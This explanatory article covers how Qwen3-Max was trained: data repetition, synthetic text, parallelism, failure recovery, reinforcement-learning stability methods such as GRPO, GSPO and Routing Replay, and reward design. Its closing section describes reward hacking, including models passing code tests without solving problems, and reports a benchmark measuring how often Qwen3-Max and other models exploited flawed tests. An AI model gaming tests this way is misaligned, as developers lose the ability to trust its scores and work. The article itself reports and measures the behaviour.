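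Repeating training text would matter more for Qwen3-Max than for its smaller relatives. Jha and colleagues trained dense models and mixtures of experts with up to 8.5 billion parameters on a fixed number of tokens, drawn from smaller and smaller pools of text. With 80 million active parameters, dense models could be trained on the same text about eight times with little harm, while mixtures of experts began to get worse at four. The mixtures of experts were better than the dense models on fresh text, but worse by 32 repetitions. The damage depended on total parameters, which Alibaba increased most clearly in Qwen3-Max.

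The likely cause is the specialization that makes experts useful. Jha and colleagues found that the router's choices settle early in training, so each expert keeps seeing the same small part of the text and can memorize it. Models with more specialized experts also overfitted more. The global-batch load-balancing loss increases specialization, so it may also increase overfitting, but Jha and colleagues did not compare load-balancing losses.

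Qwen3-Max probably avoided the worst of this. Only a small part of a corpus this size is probably scarce enough to need many repetitions, and in the experiments fresh web text partly protected a model from overfitting to repeated scientific papers, though not to repeated code. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, also reduced the harm.

### Text written by other models

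Synthetic text is an alternative to repeating data, and it can be very effective in the right proportion. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model produced the synthetic text, mainly by rewriting web pages in clear, encyclopedia-like prose or as questions and answers, and by writing new textbook chapters from a few keywords.

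At the larger data budgets, a mixture of one-third rephrased and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss as web text alone with a fifth to a tenth of the training. Rephrased text alone brought no such gain, and its best share of the mixture settled at around 30 percent. Textbook text alone was clearly worse than web text. A mixture with one-third textbook text beat web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two-thirds did worse.

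The Qwen corpus could easily be below that level, though nobody outside Alibaba can check. Other developers have gone further, including Arcee, whose partners produced over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the 20-trillion-token mixture behind Trinity Large. Kang and colleagues' speedup probably overstates what Alibaba gained, because they compared against an unfiltered web crawl. Rewriting improves messy pages a great deal, but the Qwen team had already labeled and filtered its text. Kang and colleagues also measured loss only on English text without code or mathematics, the two subjects for which the Qwen team used specialized models to generate text.

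In their experiments, larger models tolerated high shares of synthetic text less well, and the advantage of adding textbook text seemed to shrink as models grew. The Qwen team tuned its mixture on small models, so the mixture may have contained more synthetic text than was ideal for the trillion-parameter Qwen3-Max.

The more serious worry is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of other models gradually lose the variety of real text. According to the survey in *Context Collapse* (2026), rare facts and expressions disappear first. It also cites a theoretical result that even 0.1 percent synthetic text can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Kang and colleagues saw no decline with rephrased text at foreseeable scales, but mixtures with textbook text did show the predicted pattern.

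The difference probably comes from the source of the content. A rephrased page keeps the content a person wrote, while a model that writes a textbook chapter from keywords has to supply the facts from memory and may get them wrong. The Qwen team made textbooks and question-and-answer text but has not explained how closely its models worked from existing documents. The Qwen corpus seems to follow the standard advice to add synthetic text to human text without replacing it, but Kang and colleagues tested only one round of training on such a mix. If each generation of Qwen models writes part of the next one's corpus, errors could accumulate.

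### Keeping the chips busy

A trillion parameters do not fit on one chip, so engineers have to divide the model among many, which leaves chips idle while others finish their work. Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a few consecutive layers. A micro-batch of text passes through the groups in order, and then the corrections pass back through them. While one group works on the first micro-batch, the group before it can start on the second.

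The last group has to wait at the start for the first micro-batch to arrive, and it sits idle again at the end while the final corrections travel back. Engineers call these gaps bubbles. With p groups and m equally long micro-batches, the idle share of the time in a simple schedule is:

(p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

With four groups and four micro-batches, the chips are idle for 3/7 of the time, or 43 percent. With 32 micro-batches, the share falls to 3/35, or 9 percent. The amount of text in each update limits how many micro-batches there can be.

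Chips also wait while they exchange tokens at every expert layer. Calculation and communication use different hardware, so a good schedule can do both at once. According to *FlowMoE* (2025), earlier systems mostly overlapped only the experts' calculations with the token exchange. That left out attention, routing and the sharing of parameter corrections between chips, which took up 30 to 36 percent of each training step in four test models.

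Alibaba's engineers handled this with PAI-FlashMoE, part of the company's Platform for AI, which it also sells to cloud customers. Alibaba describes it only as an efficient "multi-level pipeline parallelism strategy". The levels may be splitting the model into groups of layers and overlapping calculation with communication within each layer, but that is a guess.

Alibaba credits this tool with the 30 percent efficiency gain over Qwen2.5-Max-Base. The gain is in model FLOPs utilization, the share of the chips' maximum arithmetic speed that goes into calculations the model needs. It is a relative gain, so utilization could have risen from 30 to 39 percent, for example. The same training run on the same chips would take 23 percent less time. Because Alibaba compared two different models, differences in the size and number of their experts could account for some of the gain.

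### ChunkFlow and million-token passages

Training on very long passages requires a lot of memory. To work out how to correct the parameters, the chips have to store the calculation's intermediate results, known as activations, which take up more memory as the passage gets longer. The usual solution, context parallelism, divides one passage among many chips. This solves the memory problem, but the chips then spend time exchanging data, and short passages gain nothing from being divided.

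Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Long Context Fine-tuning with Chunk Flow*, examined a public collection of chatbot conversations. Over 99 percent were shorter than 4,000 tokens, while the longest had about 300,000. If engineers set up training for the longest texts, most of the memory goes unused most of the time. On a 7-billion-parameter model with a limit of 32,000 tokens, memory use peaked at 75 gigabytes but stayed below 45 in 97.7 percent of steps. Raising the limit to 256,000 tokens required 16 chips instead of four, which made training on the shorter texts about 65 percent slower.

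The team, most of whom work at Alibaba, designed ChunkFlow to make the pieces of work equal in size. It packs short texts together and cuts long ones up, so that no chunk exceeds a set number of tokens. The chunks of a long text depend on each other, because later tokens look back at earlier ones. ChunkFlow handles them in this order:

1. It processes the chunks from first to last. For each one it saves the keys and values, the numbers that later tokens need in order to look back, but it discards most of the activations.
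2. It works out the corrections from last to first, since an earlier chunk affects the errors in all the later ones.
3. When it reaches a chunk whose activations are gone, it processes that chunk again to recreate them.

Engineers can choose how many chunks' activations to keep, a number the paper calls K. Suppose a text has four chunks and K is 1. ChunkFlow then has to run the forward calculation twice for three of them. The backward calculation takes about twice as long as the forward one, so the total work rises from 12 units to 15, or 25 percent, but the chips hold the activations of one chunk instead of four. The updates are mathematically the same as in ordinary training.

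Memory use then depends mostly on the size of the chunks. With chunks of 2,000 tokens, a 7-billion-parameter model needed 41.6 gigabytes for texts of up to 32,000 tokens and 45.6 for texts of up to 256,000. The small increase comes from the saved keys and values, which still grow with the length of the text.

Equal chunks also shrink the bubbles. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, four groups of chips process four texts with lengths of 1, 1, 2 and 4 units. An ordinary schedule leaves the chips idle 57 percent of the time, because the short texts have to wait for the long one. With chunks of two units, the idle share falls to 54 percent if K is 1 and 48 percent if K is 2, but with chunks of four units and K set to 1, it rises to 60 percent. In a test on the 7-billion-parameter model, each step took 23.8 seconds with chunks of 8,000 tokens, 29.8 seconds with chunks of 2,000 and 28.9 seconds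 with chunks of 32,000.

Yuan and colleagues compared ChunkFlow with Megatron-LM, a widely used training program, on Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. ChunkFlow was up to 4.53 times as fast. But they measured this in fine-tuning, on a dataset where 98 percent of the texts had fewer than 1,000 tokens, so there was much to gain from packing. They suggested that the method would also suit long-context pretraining but did not test it there.

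Alibaba reports that ChunkFlow processed three times as many tokens in the same time as context parallelism when training Qwen3-Max, and credits it with making million-token training possible. If the long-context text resembled that of the earlier Qwen3 models, almost none of it was short enough to benefit much from packing. Most of the gain would then have come from cutting up long passages so that each could be divided among fewer chips. Alibaba has not published the experiment behind the threefold figure.

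### Recovering from hardware failures

In a large training run, every chip has to finish its part of a step before any can start the next, so one broken chip stops them all. Failures are routine at this scale. If each chip failed once in 50,000 hours on average, a cluster of 10,000 would have a failure every five hours. Each failure wastes the time needed to notice it, replace the machine, restart and repeat all the work done since the model was last saved. Alibaba credits the fivefold drop in lost time since Qwen2.5-Max to SanityCheck, EasyCheckpoint and improvements to scheduling.

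Alibaba sells versions of these tools to its cloud customers, and the manuals for those versions explain how they work, although the Qwen team may have used different ones. *SanityCheck*, a page of Alibaba Cloud's documentation, describes a tool that tests every machine before a job starts or after it restarts. The tool can time large multiplications, measure how fast the machines exchange data and train a miniature language model. Most tests take one to five minutes on a pair of machines. The tool also looks for machines that work correctly but slowly, which are harder to notice than broken ones and can each hold up the whole cluster.

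EasyCheckpoint, probably the tool that Alibaba's manuals call EasyCkpt, reduces the work that has to be repeated after a failure. Alibaba Cloud's *Use EasyCkpt to save and resume foundation model trainings* explains that saving a model with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters can take a few minutes to tens of minutes, and training normally stops meanwhile. Engineers therefore save rarely and lose more work when something breaks. If they save every two hours, a failure loses an hour of work on average on every chip in the cluster.

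EasyCkpt copies the model from the AI chips into the machines' ordinary memory while training continues, and moves the copies to permanent storage less often. In the manual's example, it copies to memory after every step and to storage after every fifth. This works because a failed AI chip usually leaves the machine's ordinary memory intact. A failure also tends to affect only one or two machines, and other machines often hold duplicates of the missing parameters.

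Another tool, AIMaster, detects the failures and restarts the job. Alibaba doesn't mention it in the Qwen3-Max announcement, but EasyCkpt requires its software. According to Alibaba Cloud's documentation, *AIMaster*, the tool can restart a job that has written nothing to its logs for a set time, 30 minutes by default. An additional diagnostic tool looks for machines that have stopped communicating. After three minutes without communication, AIMaster removes the machine responsible and restarts the job automatically.

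## Keeping reinforcement learning stable in a very large model

Alibaba has not named the reinforcement-learning algorithm it used for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The best guides are three papers that the Qwen team published in the seven months before the model's release. All three address the risk that a large mixture-of-experts model will collapse during reinforcement learning, meaning that its scores drop sharply and further training does not restore them.

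### One step of reinforcement learning

The papers build on GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm that DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024. The model writes a group of answers to a question, and a checker scores them. GRPO then calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the answer's score and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

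On mathematics questions, a correct answer usually scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If five of sixteen answers are correct, the average score is 0.31 and the standard deviation is 0.46. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 1.48 and each wrong one −0.67. If all sixteen are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

PPO, an older algorithm, estimates advantages with a second model that is typically about as large as the one being trained. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves considerable memory and computation at a trillion parameters.

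Writing the answers takes a long time because each token depends on the ones before it, and extra chips can't speed up a single long answer. Developers therefore generate many answers at once, divide them into mini-batches and update the model after each mini-batch. After the first update, the remaining answers come from a slightly outdated version of the model, and researchers call training on them off-policy. In on-policy training, developers update the model only once before it writes new answers.

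GRPO corrects for outdated answers with an importance ratio for every token, r, the probability that the updated model gives the token divided by the probability that the old model gave it. The algorithm maximizes the average, over all questions, of:

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ min( rᵢₜAᵢ , clip(rᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ )

G is the number of answers in the group, |yᵢ| is the number of tokens in answer i, Aᵢ is its advantage and rᵢₜ is the ratio for its token t. The clip function replaces a ratio outside the limits with the nearest limit. The Qwen team used limits of 0.8 and 1.27 in its tests. Once a token in a good answer has become more than 1.27 times as likely, raising its probability further doesn't increase the total, so the token stops affecting the update. A token in a bad answer also stops affecting the update once its ratio falls below 0.8.

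Clipping works in only one direction for each kind of answer. If a token in a bad answer has become five times as likely, it stays in the update with five times the usual weight.

### Why a mixture of experts disturbs the ratios

In a dense model, a small update usually changes each token's probability only slightly. In a mixture of experts, it can also change which experts process the token. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements of this on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, which has 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. After each update, about 10 percent of the experts selected for the same answer were different. The model uses eight experts per token in each of its 48 layers, so roughly 38 of a token's 384 expert choices changed.

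The importance ratio then compares the outputs of two partly different networks. A token's probability can double or halve because of the switch in experts, whether or not the answer was good. The ratios varied so much that GRPO could not train the model properly.

Zheng and colleagues also object to GRPO's token ratios in general. Importance ratios are meant to correct an average over many samples. If an outcome has a probability of 10 percent under the old model and 20 percent under the new one, counting each occurrence twice gives the right average over many samples. GRPO has only one sampled token at each position, so its ratio mostly adds noise, which builds up over long answers. The team often could not rescue a run after the resulting collapse, even by returning to an earlier checkpoint, adjusting the clipping limits or switching to other questions.

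The team's earlier remedy, Routing Replay, records which experts the old model used for each token and makes the updated model use the same ones when it calculates the ratios. Both probabilities then come from the same part of the network, and the model trains normally with GRPO. But storing and moving the records takes memory and communication, and the updated model can't use the experts its own router would now select.

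### GSPO: one ratio for the whole answer

The July 2025 paper proposed a different solution, GSPO (group sequence policy optimization). The checker scores whole answers, so GSPO also calculates one ratio for each whole answer:

sᵢ = ( π_new(yᵢ) / π_old(yᵢ) )^(1/|yᵢ|)

Here π(yᵢ) is the probability of the entire answer, which equals the product of its token probabilities. Without the exponent, a few unusual tokens could make the ratio enormous, and long answers would need different limits from short ones. The exponent turns the product into the geometric mean of the token ratios. GSPO then maximizes the average of:

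(1/G) Σᵢ min( sᵢAᵢ , clip(sᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ )

Suppose one token in a correct answer of 10,000 tokens becomes twice as likely after a change of experts, while the probabilities of the others stay the same. The token's GRPO ratio is 2, far above the limit of 1.27, so GRPO drops the token. The GSPO ratio for the answer is 2^(1/10,000), or about 1.00007, well within the team's upper limit of 1.0004, so the whole answer stays in the update. If six tokens doubled in probability, the ratio would be about 1.00042 and GSPO would drop all 10,000 tokens.

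*Rethinking GSPO* (2025) shows that this ratio equals the old model's perplexity on the answer divided by the new model's. With the team's limits, a good answer stops contributing to the update once the model's perplexity on it has fallen by about 0.04 percent.

Such narrow limits are easy to get wrong. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, warns that GSPO clips nothing if a developer keeps GRPO's limits of ±0.2. If the developer forgets the exponent, GSPO clips almost everything and the model stops learning.

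Zheng and colleagues compared the two algorithms on a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, with four updates per batch of answers. They used Routing Replay only with GRPO. The GSPO run was stable throughout, earned higher training rewards than GRPO for the same amount of computation, and did better on AIME 2024 (an American high-school mathematics competition) and two programming benchmarks.

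GSPO achieved this while clipping about a hundred times the share of tokens that GRPO did. The team took this as evidence that GRPO's token-by-token corrections are too noisy to be very useful. GSPO instead gives every token in an answer the same weight.

The paper credits GSPO with improvements in "the latest Qwen3 models", which in July 2025 meant models older than Qwen3-Max. Qwen3-Max-Thinking could plausibly have been trained with GSPO too, but the team published two more papers on the subject before the model came out, and both make that less certain.

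### When token ratios are good enough

In December 2025, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, returned to the token-level approach that the July paper had called "ill-posed". The new paper explains when it works. In theory, the exact correction for an outdated answer is the product of all its token ratios. That product varies far too much to use in training, but when every ratio is close to 1, a sum can stand in for it. If each token's ratio is 1 + δₜ, then:

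(1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂)(1 + δ₃)… ≈ 1 + δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + …

This is a first-order approximation, which means it leaves out products of the small δs. If two tokens have ratios of 1.01 and 1.02, the product is 1.0302 and the approximation gives 1.03, but if both ratios are 2, the product is 4 and the approximation gives 3. An algorithm that adds up token-level terms therefore pushes the model in nearly the right direction as long as the updated model stays close to the one that generated the answers.

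This condition is stricter for long answers. If 1,000 tokens each became 1 percent more likely, the product would be about 21,000, but the approximation would give 11. In practice, some tokens become less likely, which cancels part of the error.

Zheng and colleagues trace the gap between the two models to two causes, and write each token's ratio as the product of both:

π_new / μ_old = ( π_old / μ_old ) × ( π_new / π_old )

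Here μ denotes probabilities from the inference engine, the software that writes the answers, and π denotes those from the training engine, the software that updates the parameters. The first factor on the right is the training–inference mismatch, which arises because the two engines give slightly different probabilities even with identical parameters. The second is staleness, the effect of parameter updates made since the model wrote the answer.

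The mismatch comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. The two engines order their calculations differently to run as fast as possible. In a dense model the effect stays small. In a mixture of experts, a tiny difference can change which of two experts with almost equal scores is chosen, and the token then goes through a different part of the network.

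*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. The team, from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi and Peking University, had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in one engine and then ran the same text through the other. About 10 percent of routers selected different experts, and 94 percent of tokens used a different expert in at least one layer. Tokens whose probabilities differed by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common as in a dense Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters.

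### Two forms of Routing Replay

Each of the two causes requires a different record of which experts were used. Vanilla Routing Replay, the version the Qwen team had used with GRPO, addresses staleness. Before the first update, the training engine processes the finished answers with the old parameters, and the program records which experts the engine selects. Later updates reuse those experts.

Rollout Routing Replay, introduced by Ma and colleagues, records which experts the inference engine uses as the model generates text. The training engine then uses the same experts from the start, which reduces the mismatch and the staleness. The training engine still calculates the experts' weights with its own router, so the router can still be trained. In the team's test on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the method cut a standard measure of the gap between the engines from 0.0015 to 0.00075, close to the dense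 model's 0.00064. It slowed training by about 3.5 percent.

As a side effect, both forms of replay train the model with experts that it may not select when customers use it. Zheng and colleagues point out that vanilla replay avoids this in the first update of each batch, because the recorded experts are the ones the training engine would have chosen anyway. Rollout replay changes the experts in every update.

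### Which runs collapsed

Zheng and colleagues tested whether the benefits outweigh this bias by training a fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on 4,096 mathematics problems. The experiments took hundreds of thousands of GPU hours, at five to six GPU hours per update, so they must have included tens of thousands of updates. Each update used 1,024 answers, sixteen to each of 64 questions. The researchers deliberately made the mismatch large by using 8-bit numbers in the inference engine and 16-bit numbers in the training engine.

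The team used a simple algorithm it calls MiniRL. It subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, clips individual tokens, corrects for the mismatch and does not divide by the length of the answer. In on-policy training, where only the mismatch matters, this basic version was the most stable and scored highest. Three changes to it had different effects:

- Dividing each answer's contribution by its length lowered the scores, although training stayed stable.
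- Removing the correction for the mismatch made the run collapse quickly.
- Adding rollout replay reduced the mismatch but did not improve the scores, and it did not save the run without the correction.

The results changed when the team made several updates per batch. With two or four updates, training collapsed early if either clipping or Routing Replay was left out. Vanilla replay worked better than rollout replay with two updates, but rollout replay worked better with four and eight. Under heavy reuse of old answers, vanilla replay could not keep training stable, and its best score before the collapse was slightly lower than rollout replay's. The team suspects that rollout replay's more accurate ratios make up for its bias only when reuse is heavy.

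The stable runs all reached similar peak scores, whether on-policy or off-policy. The team also tested whether the fine-tuning before reinforcement learning affected the final scores. It fine-tuned three versions of a small experimental model from its Qwen3-Next series, using answers from Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview for one, DeepSeek-R1-0528 for another and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b for the third. After long reinforcement learning, all three ended with similar scores. The team concluded that developers should focus less on the fine-tuning examples and more on the reinforcement learning itself. The evidence is limited, since all three sets of answers came from strong reasoning models and may have been about equally good.

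The paper mentions Qwen3-Max-Thinking only in this experiment, where the preview supplied training examples for another model. The paper does not describe how the team trained the preview.

### How the two papers fit together

The July paper presented GSPO, which normalizes by length, as a way to do without Routing Replay. The December paper calls replay essential for off-policy training and reports that length normalization lowers scores. But the December experiments don't show that GSPO needs replay, because they all tested algorithms with token-level ratios. The team left clipping whole answers, as GSPO does, to future work.

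The finding about length is harder to reconcile with GSPO. Besides changing the ratio, GSPO's exponent divides each answer's contribution to the update by the answer's length. In on-policy training, if the program calculates both probabilities in the training engine, every ratio is 1. GRPO and GSPO then make the same update, including the division by length that lowered scores in December. With several updates per batch, GSPO's steadier ratios may help more than the division by length hurts, but neither paper measures the trade-off.

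Ma and colleagues did combine GSPO with replay. They trained a fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B model for up to 180 steps and reported the best average score of each run on four mathematics benchmarks:

| Updates per batch | Method | Best average score | Step of collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | GRPO | 48.8 | 120 |
| 8 | GSPO | 66.8 | None |
| 8 | GRPO with rollout replay | 68.1 | None |
| 8 | GSPO with rollout replay | 69.0 | None |
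| 1 | GRPO | 62.2 | 60 |
| 1 | GRPO with a capped mismatch correction | 66.2 | 105 |
| 1 | GRPO with rollout replay | 71.8 | None |

GSPO was stable without replay, as the July paper had claimed, but replay still raised its score by about two points. The last row conflicts with the December paper, in which rollout replay did not improve on-policy training and did not prevent a collapse when the mismatch correction was missing. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier study's shorter runs and more precise inference engine, which made its test milder. Rollout replay may therefore delay some collapses without preventing them.

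### Objections to GSPO

Several later papers criticize GSPO's exponent. *VESPO* (2026) and *ReSPO* (2026) both point out that GSPO gives two answers the same weight if the geometric mean of their token ratios is the same, however long they are. If that mean is 1.0003, an answer of 1,000 tokens has become 1.35 times as likely overall and one of 10,000 tokens about 20 times as likely, but GSPO weights both by 1.0003.

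Short answers also reach the limits more easily. If one token's probability doubles, the ratio hardly changes in an answer of 10,000 tokens. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, the ratio rises to 1.0007, which is above the upper limit, so GSPO drops the whole answer if it was a good one.

*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this as a trade-off. Single-token ratios are fairly steady but give a systematically wrong correction, while the full product is correct on average but extremely noisy. GSPO's exponent reduces the noise but makes the correction wrong again. GSPO's ratios usually stay within a few ten-thousandths of 1, so they hardly reweight answers and serve mainly to filter some out.

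In *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) of Microsoft Research and Peking University argue that GSPO doesn't address the changes in routing and can discard useful tokens along with the few that have changed too much. They tried freezing the router and using Routing Replay, and found both too restrictive. Their method, RSPO, measures how far the router's scores for each token have moved and gives less weight to the tokens with the largest shifts.

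On five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 74.2 before this training. Training with GRPO lowered the average to 71.5, while GSPO raised it to 76.4 and RSPO raised it to 77.1. RSPO's 0.7-point lead over GSPO is small for benchmarks of this size, and GSPO scored slightly higher on AIME 2024. The experiment is therefore better evidence that GSPO outperforms plain GRPO than that RSPO outperforms GSPO. In November 2026, *What Broke & Why* still recommended GSPO as the default for mixtures of experts.

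### The Qwen team's softer alternative

The Qwen team itself published a competitor to GSPO in November 2025, two months before it released Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization*, replaced clipping with a gradual reduction. Their algorithm, SAPO, multiplies each token's unclipped update by:

w = 4p(1 − p), where p = 1 / (1 + e^(−τ(r − 1)))

The weight w is 1 when the token's ratio r is 1 and falls smoothly toward zero as r rises, at a rate controlled by the setting τ. With τ at 1, the value the team used for good answers, a token whose probability has doubled keeps 79 percent of its unclipped update, and one whose probability has risen fivefold keeps 7 percent. In the earlier example, where six tokens in a 10,000-token answer doubled in probability, GRPO would drop those six and GSPO would drop the entire answer. SAPO would reduce the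 weight of the six and leave the others unchanged.

The team set τ slightly higher for bad answers, at 1.05, so that the weight falls faster. Making one token less likely raises the probability of many others, most of which are unsuitable in a vocabulary of hundreds of thousands of tokens. Training was most stable with this setting and least stable when the team set τ lower for bad answers than for good ones.

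Gao and colleagues tested SAPO on a fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with four updates per batch. For comparison, they ran GSPO and GRPO with Routing Replay, using the July paper's settings, and both runs collapsed early. SAPO remained stable without Routing Replay and reached higher scores on three mathematics benchmarks.

The GSPO result is surprising because the July paper reported a stable run with the same base model and settings. The November paper does not explain the difference. The questions or the fine-tuned starting model may have differed, and either could affect whether a run stays stable. The paper also says that every method may become unstable eventually, so SAPO's advantage may be that it stays stable for longer.

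The team used SAPO to train its Qwen3-VL image-and-text models. By the end of 2025 it had published three workable approaches: GSPO, SAPO, and token-level training with clipping and Routing Replay. It could have used any of them for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, or switched between them during the months of training.

### Experience at a trillion parameters

The Qwen team's controlled tests used models at most about a thirtieth the size of Qwen3-Max. The closest published run is Ring-1T's. Ring-1T is an open reasoning model from Ant Group's Ling team with a trillion parameters, about 50 billion of them active. *Every Step Evolves* (2025), which describes its training, reports that with ordinary GRPO, the size of the updates and the mismatch between the two engines both grew rapidly. It also proves that, under certain conditions, the mismatch grows by at least a fixed proportion at every step, so a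 small initial error can compound.

The Ling team's solution, IcePop, is a modified GRPO that handles the mismatch and the staleness separately. For each token, it divides the training engine's probability by the inference engine's, using the old parameters in both. If the ratio is between 0.5 and 5, IcePop multiplies the token's update by it. Otherwise it leaves the token out. For example, if the inference engine gave a token a probability of 0.10 and the training engine gives it 0.04, the ratio is 0.4 and IcePop leaves out the token. GRPO's usual clipping then deals with staleness.

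IcePop largely stopped the mismatch from growing and stabilized the run. Each step of the main stage used 480 questions, with eight answers per question and a limit of 65,536 tokens per answer. A later stage on general tasks went back to GRPO with a limit of 32,768 tokens, so GRPO can still be usable at this size. The run shows that a trillion-parameter model can train stably without GSPO or Routing Replay. But the team acknowledged that IcePop does not remove the underlying numerical differences, which could still cause instability.

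Methods that speed up training can add to the staleness. To avoid waiting for the longest answers, the Ling team stopped generation once the finished answers reached a set number of tokens. The updated model then continued the unfinished answers in the next step, so several versions of the model could write parts of the same answer. Each step took about two-thirds as long as before, and benchmark scores stayed about the same.

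*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on length normalization from a newer trillion-parameter model by Ant Group and its university partners. They trained it with reinforcement learning directly from a base model, without example answers written by people. Their ratio divides the updated model's probability in the training engine by the old model's in the inference engine, so it covers both mismatch and staleness. They capped this ratio from above but kept every token in the update.

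At first the team did not divide by length, because they wanted the base model to write longer answers. The answers became extremely long and repetitive, the mismatch grew with them, and training eventually collapsed. The team then removed redundant parts from the shortest correct answers and fine-tuned the original base model on the results. This preserved much of what the model had learned and made the mismatch much smaller. In the next stage the team divided by length, and training remained stable over many steps.

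This seems to contradict the December paper, in which dividing by length only lowered scores, but the two teams faced different problems. The Qwen team started from a model that could already reason and limited its answers to 32,768 tokens, while Tang and colleagues needed to stop answers from growing indefinitely. Tang and colleagues also changed several things between stages, so their results do not show how much dividing by length contributed. For a model like Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which writes very long answers, some control over length could be worth a small loss in accuracy.

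### Newer work on replay

Papers published since Qwen3-Max-Thinking's release have examined the drawbacks of Routing Replay more closely. When the router changes but the program keeps sending tokens to the old experts, the experts that the router would now select aren't trained on those tokens. *Router Drift Control* (2026) analyzes how this biases the updates in rollout replay.

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PR²*, tried to predict the changes. They added a small predictor to each router that learns how its choices shift during the updates. While the model writes, it already uses the experts that the predictor expects the router to prefer soon, and training then replays those. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with each method and averaged its accuracy, in percent, on four mathematics benchmarks:

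| Updates per batch | GRPO | GSPO | GRPO with vanilla replay | GRPO with predictive replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34.7 | 35.8 | 37.6 | 46.8 |
| 4 | 30.6 | 36.5 | 33.2 | 46.2 |
| 8 | 30.3 | 33.2 | 33.7 | 41.9 |

Vanilla replay and GSPO scored close to each other, and neither was consistently better. Predictive replay was 8 to 13 points ahead of both. On two other models, its lead over vanilla replay was much smaller, at 1.2 to 3.4 points on Moonlight-16B-A3B and less than one point on OLMoE-1B-7B. It is therefore hard to predict how much a trillion-parameter model would benefit.

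In *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) use replay for a different purpose. With GRPO, a model learns only from groups whose answers receive different scores, and the answers become more alike as training goes on. The researchers therefore vary which experts the model uses as it writes, keeping those with the highest scores and choosing the rest partly at random from the next best candidates. They record these choices and replay them in training, which prevents the randomness from adding to the mismatch. On mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base scored 3.2 points higher on average with this method than with GRPO.

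## Rewards for factual knowledge, instruction following and user preferences

Software can check answers in mathematics and programming, but most requests to a chatbot have no single correct answer, so developers need other ways to score the replies. Alibaba Cloud mentions its rewards for Qwen3-Max-Thinking only when describing tool training. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* is again the best guide to the rewards for general behavior. It describes those used for the earlier Qwen3 models and reports how scores changed between training stages.

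### Four stages of post-training

Post-training is all the training a model gets after pretraining. The Qwen team put its largest Qwen3 models through four stages of it.

The team began by fine-tuning on examples of long reasoning. It collected problems in mathematics, code, logic and science, each with a verified answer or a set of code tests. An older model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, filtered out problems that were hard to check and problems it could solve without writing out its reasoning. QwQ-32B, an earlier Qwen reasoning model, then wrote several solutions to each remaining problem. The team discarded solutions that reached a wrong answer, repeated themselves, mixed languages or looked like guesses. It kept this stage short to teach the form of long reasoning and leave most of the improvement to reinforcement learning.

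The team then used GRPO for reinforcement learning on reasoning. This took only 3,995 problems, which were absent from the earlier examples and as hard as possible while still within the model's reach. Over 170 training steps, the AIME 2024 score of Qwen3-235B-A22B rose from 70.1 to 85.1.

At this point the model could reason at length but had not learned to answer directly. In the third stage, the team fine-tuned it on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning. The model had written the examples with reasoning, using problems from the first stage. The examples without reasoning covered tasks such as writing, translation and role-play, and had an empty space where the reasoning would go. A flag in the request told the model which kind of answer to give. Without being trained to do so, the model also became able to answer from unfinished reasoning when software cuts the reasoning short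 and inserts a sentence saying that time is limited.

The last stage was general reinforcement learning on more than 20 tasks, each with its own scoring criteria. Some tasks rewarded the model for following instructions or keeping to a format, and others for using tools correctly or giving answers that people like. In one group of tasks, the model had to answer from retrieved documents without making things up.

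Alibaba must also have trained both modes into the January release of Qwen3-Max, but it has not said whether it used the same four stages.

### Three kinds of reward

A rule-based reward comes from a fixed check. If a user asks for a product description of under 100 words that mentions the price twice, a short program can count the words and the prices. The Qwen team says well-designed rules are precise enough to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. But a rule can't catch problems it doesn't measure. The word and price check would pass 90 words of nonsense that mentioned the price twice, and a model can pass a code test by returning the expected outputs without solving the problem.

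*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) checked 22 models for this kind of cheating, using tasks that a model can pass only by exploiting flaws in the tests. Qwen3-Max's January snapshot cheated on 1.29 percent of them, compared with 0.32 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and none for GPT-5.2. The published rates rise in steps of about 0.32 points, which suggests roughly 309 tasks. Qwen3-Max therefore probably cheated on four tasks and Gemini 3 Pro on one, a gap too small to mean much.

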